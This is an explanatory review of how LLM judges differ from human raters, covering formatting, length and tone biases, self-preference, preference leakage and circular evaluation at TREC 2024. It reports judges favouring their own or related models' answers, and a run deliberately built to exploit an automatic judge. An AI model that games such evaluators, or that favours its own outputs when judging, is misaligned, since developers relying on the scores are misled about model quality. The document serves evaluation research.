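One study compared eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh when judges were compared with human raters using forced choices, where each rater picks a single answer. When the comparison used response sets, where raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. These rankings are of judges, but a developer who picks the wrong judge will carry its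 errors into any ranking of models.

The human response sets in this experiment were estimates, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed a probability that someone who had picked one label would also have accepted the other, and varied it. When this probability was below about 0.2, the best measure based on forced choices selected judges almost as well as response sets did. The experiment shows that the procedure can reverse a ranking, but not how often it does so in practice. To find out, developers would have to collect real response sets. In the simulations, 100 items labelled both ways were enough to convert the remaining forced choices into response sets fairly well. An easier remedy for new projects is to add a "maybe" option and explain exactly when to use it.

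What labellers read also affects their labels. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares LLMs with people who had read a court's opinion together with the dissent from the same case. Every model agreed with these people more when it received both texts together than when it received each separately. An LLM judge that sees less context than the human labellers may seem biased when it has done a different task.

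### Whose labels count

Even if people in one group agree and the procedure records their views accurately, another group may have different preferences. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalysed five collections of creative writing, containing 1,471 stories by people and AI systems, with ratings from 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and variation in sentiment. They then trained a classifier for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would rate higher, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

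The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The second, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in sentiment. Literature students were divided between the groups. Marco and colleagues argue that these differences help explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI writing and others find the opposite. In one collection, lay readers preferred the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons. In two others, critics preferred it in 13.1% and 2.2% of comparisons.

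However, the lay readers and the critics read different texts. The lay readers compared film synopses by average writers with the output of BART, a small language model. The critics compared GPT-4 with the author Patricio Pron in one collection, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with stories from *The New Yorker* in the other. The preference rates therefore reflect both who labelled the texts and who or what wrote them. The feature weights are somewhat better evidence, but each reader's weights come from the texts in a single collection, and a feature that hardly varies there cannot seem important. Having both groups read the same stories would separate the effect of the readers from that of the texts.

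Nakamura and colleagues had different groups label the same texts. They gave 165 crowd workers the instructions that three political scientists had used, and each worker labelled 20 texts from one task. The LLMs agreed with the political scientists more than the crowd workers did. If the political scientists' reading is the one that matters, a good LLM judge may therefore produce better labels than a crowd-labelled gold set contains.

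Which group's labels should count cannot be determined statistically. A publisher of popular fiction and a literary magazine could reasonably build different gold sets from the same stories. Developers can keep each group's labels separate so that averaging does not hide disagreements. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation of 28 models designed for this purpose, with 23,404 participants recruited by age, ethnicity, location and political affiliation.

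### When a disagreement counts as judge bias

Human labellers also disagree with each other, so a mismatch with a human label does not by itself show that a judge is biased. It is more useful to call a judge biased if it disagrees with humans more than they disagree with each other, or if its disagreements consistently lean one way.

There are statistical tests for the first condition. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced one for datasets in which the same people label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, extended it to datasets in which different people label different items. Their test repeatedly draws a sample of items, takes three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It then measures how much the alpha among the three labels changes. The judge passes if the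 test can rule out, at the 5% level, a fall in alpha larger than this margin:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, a judge passes if replacing one label with its own leaves alpha at 0.56 or higher. Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%. On a dataset called Loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90, so the margin was only 0.01. Even the best judge lowered alpha to 0.61, a much larger drop than ambiguity among the human labellers can explain.

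A set of images with independent reference labels provided a check on the test. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items are often enough, but failure on a small set is weak evidence of bias. In simulations with 100 items, 12% of judges that were more accurate than people still failed.

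The test works only when the human labellers agree to some extent. In the simulations, judges that labelled at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2. The psychiatrists' alpha was 0.147 overall and −0.203 on boundaries, so a pass on their labels would be little evidence of a judge's quality. A judge can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a minority. Running the test separately for each group fixes this. No test based on human labels can detect an error that the judge and the human labellers share.

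A judge can meet the standard's first condition and still favour one model, so the standard has a second condition. Suppose people split evenly on each of 200 comparisons between models A and B, so that no single verdict is an error. A judge with no preference between the models would choose B about 100 times, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 14. If the judge chooses B 130 times, it has a preference that these people do not share, even though each verdict matches half of them.

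For scores, the simplest check is the average difference between the judge's score and the human one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports this figure for two judges that rated the conciseness of legal reasoning on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.54 points below the human consensus, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.44 points above it. People also differ in how harshly they score. The overall averages of the most lenient and strictest psychiatrists were 0.55 points apart. A judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change their order, so developers who want to know whether they can trust a ranking should calculate the difference separately for each model and compare it with the differences between individual people.

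These checks are possible only if the gold set includes enough human labels. The Chatbot Arena comparisons that Han and Kim used have one vote each, so developers cannot use them to measure how often a second user would have disagreed with the first. A gold set that stores only the majority label has the same limitation, even if several people labelled every item. Keeping each person's label requires no extra labelling, and with three labels per item developers can check for both kinds of bias.

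## What judges reward that readers do not

A judge's disagreements with people can consistently favour one model when the judge gives more weight than people do to some feature of the writing. Suppose a judge prefers answers with headings and bullet points, and model B uses more of them than model A. The judge's labels will then favour B more often than people's labels do, even if B's content is no better. Formatting, length and tone are surface features, which anyone can measure without assessing the content.

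People respond to surface features too, so a judge that favours bullet points is not automatically biased. When LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, adjusted its users' votes for length and formatting in *Does style matter?* (2024), the ranking of models changed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as judges. Researchers can separate bias from a shared preference by giving people and judges the same pairs of answers and counting how often each chooses the version with the feature. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and a judge does so 65% of the time, the judge's bias is the 5-point difference between them, not its 15-point distance from an even split.

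### Formatting

Chatbots often write in markdown, which uses plain-text symbols to mark headings, bullet points and bold type. This formatting can make a technical answer easier to follow, but a judge may have learned to reward it even where it doesn't help. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 answers twice, once in markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. Five judges saw each pair in both orders, and all five chose markdown more often than prose. The difference between the two shares of verdicts was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

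Soumik and a volunteer then read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use.

| | Markdown | Prose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two people did. Llama's gap of 17 points understates its preference, because it chose markdown in 22 of the 23 pairs where it picked a winner. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose markdown in 57% of the pairs where it picked a winner, the same share as the people.

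Only two readers supplied the human verdicts, and one of them designed the experiment. They agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who had picked the first response every time. The 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which covers chance variation between verdicts but not differences between readers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference is too strong for that margin to explain, but two people cannot establish how often readers in general prefer markdown.

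These results also cannot show whether readers' preferences depend on the topic, as the judges' did. Claude's score was 1.00 on maths and factual questions, where it always chose markdown, and zero on creative writing. If most readers also want headings and lists in technical answers, the bias there is smaller than the scores suggest. Soumik recommends converting all answers to one format before judging. Asking the judges to reason step by step helped only partly, lowering Claude's overall score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

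### Length

Longer answers are often more complete, so length is a reasonable clue to quality, but a judge that relies on it will also reward padding. Soumik tested this with two kinds of pairs. In the first, a model expanded short answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the padded versions, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the short ones. In the second, Soumik cut long answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

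*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Trained annotators and 12 judges each picked the better response, or a tie, on five criteria, including naturalness, safety and overall quality. The judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time on average, and people chose it 60.2% of the time. People therefore share about 10 of the 15 points by which the judges exceed an even split. Ten of the 12 judges favoured length more than people did. On overall quality, the judges favoured the longer response no more than people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more when one response was at least twice as long. Because these were ordinary responses, the longer ones also had different content, which the judges may have been rewarding.

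Ties account for some of the gap. A tie counts as half a vote for each response, which pulls the figure towards 50%, and people called ties much more often than judges did. On safety, people called 95% of pairs ties, so their figure was 51.0%, compared with 57.2% for the judges. On overall quality, where only 14% of human labels were ties, the gap was 3.2 points.

Length bias also varies between judges. GPT-4o-mini's preference for length exceeded people's by 11.3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.8. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in one of its four judges, and warned that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

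Developers began correcting for length in 2024. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, a model could raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used logistic regression to estimate the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, given the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The corrected score is the predicted win rate when both answers are equally long. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

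The correction for length was incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length instruction changed. Length also affects readers' choices, so removing its whole effect would remove a preference that readers share with the judge. A developer who wants to predict readers' choices should remove only the amount by which the judge's preference exceeds theirs, and measuring that requires human labels.

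### Tone

Tone is harder to isolate, because rewriting an answer in another tone can change what it claims. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested epistemic markers, phrases such as "I'm certain" or "I think" that show how sure a writer is. Every judge, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers that contained them, especially when they expressed uncertainty. This would happen if judges treated confidence as a sign of correctness. Readers may also mark these answers down, in which case the penalty would not be a bias in the sense used here, although it would still lower the scores of honest answers.

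Tone may also affect human votes. After newer models had become more emotionally expressive, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and positive or negative sentiment to the features that Chatbot Arena adjusts for. In fiction, a judge's preferences can be far more uniform than readers'. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while readers' preferences were mixed.

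### Resemblance to the judge's own output

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. One proposed mechanism is familiarity, which researchers measure by perplexity. A model has low perplexity on text it can easily predict, such as its own writing. A second proposed mechanism is that the judge recognises its own work. The judge may also share a style, or an idea of what a good answer contains, with the model that wrote the answer.

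A judge that puts its own answers first may simply have written the best ones, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier measurements for mixing the two. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer:

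rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other seven judges gave them about 4.7. A developer who used Sol as the only judge would put Sol at or near the top, but the eight judges together put it fourth. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, yet its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but still ranked its answers 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

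Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by physicians, so these figures only compare judges with other judges. Sol's ranking could in principle be closer to the doctors' than the other seven are. Mikhailov and colleagues used human labels instead. They calculated how much more often a judge chose a related model's responses than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges to remove any preference that judges have in general. In nine of 12 combinations of judge and related model, the judge still favoured the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 points. Among the other three, GPT-4o-mini disfavoured GPT-4's responses by 7.0 points, although it favoured its own by 10.0, and Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2.

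Judges don't need to know who wrote an answer to favour their own. When Ansari and colleagues named the author of every answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. Style is a likely cause of the bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having ten models judge sets of story constraints selected from a shared list. The sets had no writing style, although the selections still differed recognisably from model to model. Self-preference disappeared when the judges worked blind. When the sets were labelled, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

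Familiarity seems to explain only part of judges' preference for their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio that equals 1 when there is no self-preference. Among the outputs that judges found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 for code, though only 1.03 for medical answers. Self-preference was stronger for outputs that a judge identified as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 for code.

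### Finding the features automatically

Experiments like these cover only the features that someone thought to test. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) searched for features without choosing them in advance. It used a method developed for human preferences in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith combined three collections of response pairs in which people had chosen the better response, and left out questions with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged the remaining 27,734 pairs.

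The method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives x, which represents how the two responses differ. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from only a few features at a time, then approximates each difference as a sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₃₂d₃₂

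Here b is a constant, and each d is a feature, a pattern that the network learns from the data and that is the same for every pair. Each a is an activation, which measures how much the two responses in a particular pair differ on that feature. It is positive if the first response has more of the feature and negative if the second does. On average, only about four of the 32 activations are non-zero. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) explains that this restriction encourages each feature to specialise in something meaningful.

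The features start out without descriptions. GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs that activate a feature most strongly and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example a substantive reply rather than a brief refusal. GPT-5 mini then reads 100 other pairs and picks the response in each that better fits the description. The description counts as valid if these picks match the activations better than chance. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed.

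The last step is a logistic regression for each feature, using only the pairs in which that feature is active:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + βD + γL)

D is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is negative. L is the difference in word count, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The feature's effect is the average change in the predicted probability when D goes from 0 to 1 and L stays the same. With α = −0.1, β = 0.4 and L = 0, for example, the probability rises from 47.5% to 57.4%, an effect of about 10 points. Wedgwood and colleagues fitted the regression separately to people's choices and to each judge's. These are some of the largest differences, with the last two from a separate collection of legal advice on Reddit:

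| What the response does | Judge | Effect compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy | All three | at least 7 points lower |
| Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 6 points lower |
| Fulfils a sensitive request instead of refusing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 4 points lower |
| Gives detailed legal advice beyond "call the police" | GPT-5.1 | about 16 points higher |
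| Explains facts and formal processes instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance | GPT-5.1 | about 16 points higher |

All three judges were more likely to prefer a response if it emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes rather than flexibility and uncertainty, while people were less likely to prefer it. Several of these features concern content or policy more than style. A developer may want a judge that favours refusals more than users do, but that judge will favour models that refuse more often.

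The features also help explain self-preference. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. The feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore come from a shared refusal policy.

The regression controls for length but not for the other features, so two features that often occur together can each seem to have the other's effect. The method is therefore better for finding features to test than for proving why a judge chose a response. A follow-up like the markdown experiment would change one of those features, keep the rest of the response fixed, and show both versions to people and judges.

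On the combined data, the three judges agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with one another on about 82%. On two Reddit collections, one of legal advice and one about academia, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preferences only about 30% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so GPT-5.1 appears to have systematically chosen against the Reddit users. Wedgwood and colleagues found that on academic questions the users preferred short, informal comments and GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. But labels stored in the wrong order would also turn 70% agreement into 30%, so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. Even if it is correct, both the people and the texts changed between the two datasets, so the drop does not measure the effect of either alone.

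### Charts and checks in data-science reports

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with much longer outputs. Users of its website upload data and a question, and two AI agents each analyse the data and write a full report. The user votes for one report before learning which models produced them. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 agents. Three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, then voted on 500 of the same pairs.

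| Share of choices for the report with … | Users | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| a shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| more generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| more tool calls (steps such as running code) | 60.6% | 67.9% |

Users favoured reports with more figures and pages more than the judges did, while the judges favoured signs of analytical work. In their explanations, the judges emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for conclusions. Users and judges chose the report with more words at rates only 2.9 points apart, so users were not just choosing the longer report. Reports with more figures may also be better in other ways, but they were still more likely to win after Sun and colleagues adjusted all 2,038 votes for model identity and eight other features. Word count had no clear effect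 in the same analysis.

Each judge's votes produced a different ranking of the agents. Sun and colleagues compared each one with the users' ranking on the same 500 pairs, using Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, runs from −1 to 1.

| Judge | Agreement with users' votes | Correlation with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

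Some of the mismatch in rankings is probably noise, because each agent appears in only about 83 of the 500 pairs on average and each pair has one user's vote. The correlations therefore cannot show how much of the mismatch comes from the judges' preferences.

### Careful judges and hurried readers

A judge may sometimes differ from people because it has read the answer more carefully. Sun and colleagues suggest that users often look for key findings quickly and do not check the methods. In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the report judged more correct in 15 of these pairs, and the judges chose it in 25 to 29. In one pair, on a survival analysis, the user preferred the report with better charts, but two of the judges praised the other for handling incomplete observations properly and not treating a non-significant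 result as proof that two groups were the same. If they were right, ranking reports by users' votes would reward attractive charts over sound statistics.

However, the judges decided which report was more correct, so the 37 pairs cannot show that the judges were right. A convincing explanation from a judge is also weak evidence that its verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people judges' explanations for verdicts that contradicted the human labels, and asked which verdict each explanation supported. People chose the judge's own verdict in 87% of cases. A judge can argue coherently for either side, so only someone qualified to check the statistics could settle which reports were correct.

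Human readers have weaknesses of this kind too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws, and found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. The evaluators included language models, so this result is not a reason to trust judges more than people.

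Rushed human annotation cannot explain most of the biases described above. The annotators in Mikhailov and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for every choice. Most of the judges still favoured longer responses and models related to them more than the annotators did. In Soumik's pairs, the markdown and prose versions had the same content and the padded answers added no facts, so closer reading would not have revealed a better answer.

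The objection is stronger for whole reports on questions with checkable answers, where a careful judge could find errors that a user missed. A developer can test this by having specialists check a sample of the disputed items without seeing either label. If the specialists usually agree with the judge, the human labels are a poor standard for correctness, though they still record which report users preferred.

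## When models are built from the judge's own labels

A judge's preferences can distort a comparison even when the judge wasn't used to build the models, but developers often do use it for that. They train models on its labels, use it to filter training examples, or try many versions of a model and keep the one it scores highest. The model then picks up the judge's errors along with its correct decisions. It gives the judge's label on more of the disputed items, which raises its siding rate. A set labelled by the same judge therefore overstates the model's progress. Researchers call this circular evaluation.

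Dietz and colleagues compare evaluating a model with the same judge whose labels were used to build it to grading BM25, a classic keyword search method, against its own results. If evaluators declared BM25's top ten documents to be the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would take that as evidence that it works. The problem is harder to notice with an LLM judge because most of its labels are right and the model often does improve.

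The earlier formulas separate real improvement from flattery. As before, u is the share of items that are undisputed and correct, d the share that are disputed, and a the siding rate. If training changes u and a, then:

change in human-based score = change in u − d × (change in a)

change in judge-based score = change in u + d × (change in a)

Take model A from the earlier example, with d = 0.15 and a siding rate of 0.4, and suppose that training on the judge's labels raises the siding rate to 0.8:

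| | Score against human labels | Score against judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 79% |
| After training, if u rises by 3 points | 79% | 88% |
| After training, if u rises by 10 points | 86% | 95% |

The judge-based score rises in both cases, but in the first case the model has become worse by human standards. A model that copied the judge perfectly would score 100% against the judge's labels and 85% against human labels, because the judge agrees with human labels 85% of the time.

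A model can learn only the judge errors that are predictable from the text. If the judge's errors were random, training on them would add noise but would not raise the siding rate on new items. Even without training on the judge's labels, a developer who tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest judge-based score is partly selecting for agreement with the judge's mistakes. This is because, among models with equal human-based scores, the one with the highest judge-based score always has the highest siding rate. In the maths experiment by Afzal and colleagues, a classifier could learn GPT-4o mini's mistakes from the training labels and gain validation accuracy by repeating them, but it would lose accuracy on the students' labels.

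### Preference leakage

A judge can also influence a model through text that the judge wrote. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the model that wrote the training answers is related to the judge that later scores the student. They distinguish three relationships:

- **Same model:** one model both writes the training answers and judges the student.
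- **Inheritance:** developers made one of the two models by fine-tuning the other or by training on its outputs.
- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes in one line of models, such as GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each model's answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's answers. The same three models then judged the resulting student models against one another on Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

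For each student in a pair, the bias is:

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

The leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, so the figure for GPT-4o's student is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. If there are no ties, the figure for Gemini's student is also 20%, and each judge ranks its own student first.

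| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score compares two judges with each other, so a bias they share cancels out. The values near zero for GPT-4o and Llama therefore do not show that these judges were fair.

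Li and colleagues tested the other relationships using Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini. To test inheritance, they had these students write new answers and trained a second generation on them. To test family relationships, they replaced the judges with other models from the same families as the teachers. They first used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the teachers, and then GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which belong to older series.

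| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Using the same model produced the most bias, but inheritance came close, so most of the bias remained after an extra generation of training. Being from the same model family mattered much less. Random errors may explain part of the drop with the oldest judges, since weaker judges make more of them, which pulls win rates towards 50% and shrinks the score.

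The training method mattered as much as the relationship. In one variant, the teacher wrote no answers and only chose the better of two existing ones, and the student learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This variant is the closest to training on a judge's labels, and the result suggests that a student absorbs more of a judge's preferences by imitating its writing than by learning from its verdicts. Some of the bias came from style and format, since leakage between GPT and Gemini fell by almost half when another model rewrote the answers to remove either one.

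Mixing in other data reduced the bias, but Li and colleagues found no share of the teacher's answers in the training data below which it disappeared. The judges showed this bias even though they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their students' answers. A small BERT classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time.

Leakage scores don't use human labels, so they cannot show which judge agreed more closely with people. To compare GPT-4's choices with people's, Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how often GPT-4 chose the related model when people had chosen its opponent, then subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points, though some of this may be a preference that unrelated judges share. Changing the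 prompt did not help, but adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

The evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. AlpacaEval 2.0, with a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena's users did. But the two leaderboards also use different questions, which could account for some of the gap.

Evaluators can guard against this by using a judge unrelated to the model under test. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation, or taking a vote among several judges and leaving out any related to that model. To tell whether a judge is related, evaluators need to know where the model's training data came from, which most developers do not disclose.

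### The TREC 2024 dispute

The best-documented case of circular evaluation comes from search. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test their systems on a shared collection of documents. Each team submits runs, which are ranked lists of documents for a set of queries, and NIST's assessors label some of those documents by relevance. Researchers reuse the labels for years to test new systems.

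In 2024, one part of TREC asked teams to rank 100 passages for each of 301 queries. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels for these passages with labels from UMBRELA, a judge that prompts GPT-4o to grade relevance. The study also tested two mixed procedures. In one, UMBRELA selected passages for people to label, and in the other, people revised UMBRELA's labels.

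Rankings of runs under UMBRELA's labels and under human labels agreed with a tau of 0.89, and the mixed procedures did no better. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for measuring the overall performance of runs. They did not claim that it ranks runs reliably on individual queries, where tau was only about 0.55. They also did not compare two groups of human assessors, which would have shown how close 0.89 is to the agreement between people.

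Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disputed the conclusion using the same data. They removed the 15 weakest of 75 runs, because very weak runs are easy to rank and raise tau. On the remaining 60, tau was about 0.84, so the judge and the assessors ordered about 8% of pairs differently.

They then simulated what would happen if every team built UMBRELA into its system. They sorted each run's passages by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order among passages with the same grade, and scored the new runs against both sets of labels using NDCG. NDCG ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top.

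| Runs compared | Tau before re-ranking | Tau after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

Among the top 60 runs, the share of pairs that the two sets of labels ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels. The high scores are almost automatic, because a run sorted by UMBRELA's grades loses points under UMBRELA's labels only if it failed to retrieve passages that UMBRELA grades highly.

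The changes in ranking are less certain than the inflated scores. NIST's assessors had labelled only 27 of the queries, and Clarke and Dietz give no error bars. The tau of −0.40 among the top five runs means that seven of their ten pairs were reversed. A random order would give a tau that low or lower about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the judge systematically reverses the order of the best systems. Agreement near the top was also weak before any re-ranking, and among the top 20 it fell only from 0.51 to 0.44.

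Re-ranking also made the runs more alike, so even two groups of people might disagree about their order. Some of the fall from 0.84 to 0.63 may therefore reflect the smaller differences between runs rather than copied errors. A second set of human labels for the same queries would show how much.

The same experiment also provided evidence in the judge's favour, because sorting by UMBRELA's grades consistently raised the runs' scores under human labels. In terms of the formulas, the runs gained more on undisputed items than they lost on disputed ones, so the systems had improved, though by less than the judge's labels indicated.

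Two runs that Clarke's team submitted to TREC show both outcomes. For the first, the team used an LLM to re-rank the organisers' baseline run, which moved it from ninth place to fourth under human labels and from seventh to third under UMBRELA's. The team designed the second to exploit automatic evaluation. They pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had an LLM compare the best ones in pairs. This run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so a system can benefit from the judge's errors without using the judge's exact labels.

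The two papers address partly different questions. Upadhyay and colleagues tested the judge on the runs that teams submitted, few of which included a similar judge. Clarke and Dietz asked what would happen once many did. TREC allows any automatic re-ranking, and re-ranking with UMBRELA's grades improves results, so developers have a good reason to do it. A better judge gives them a stronger reason, and its labels become less reliable for comparing the systems that use it. A tau of 0.89 on the 2024 runs cannot rule out this problem in later runs.

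TREC kept its human assessors the following year and added a task that invited teams to submit automatic relevance labels. The assessors graded passages by how many parts of a complex query each passage addressed (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 had proposed the list of parts, which people then reviewed and edited. A system that used the same models to break down the query might anticipate some of the grading criteria.

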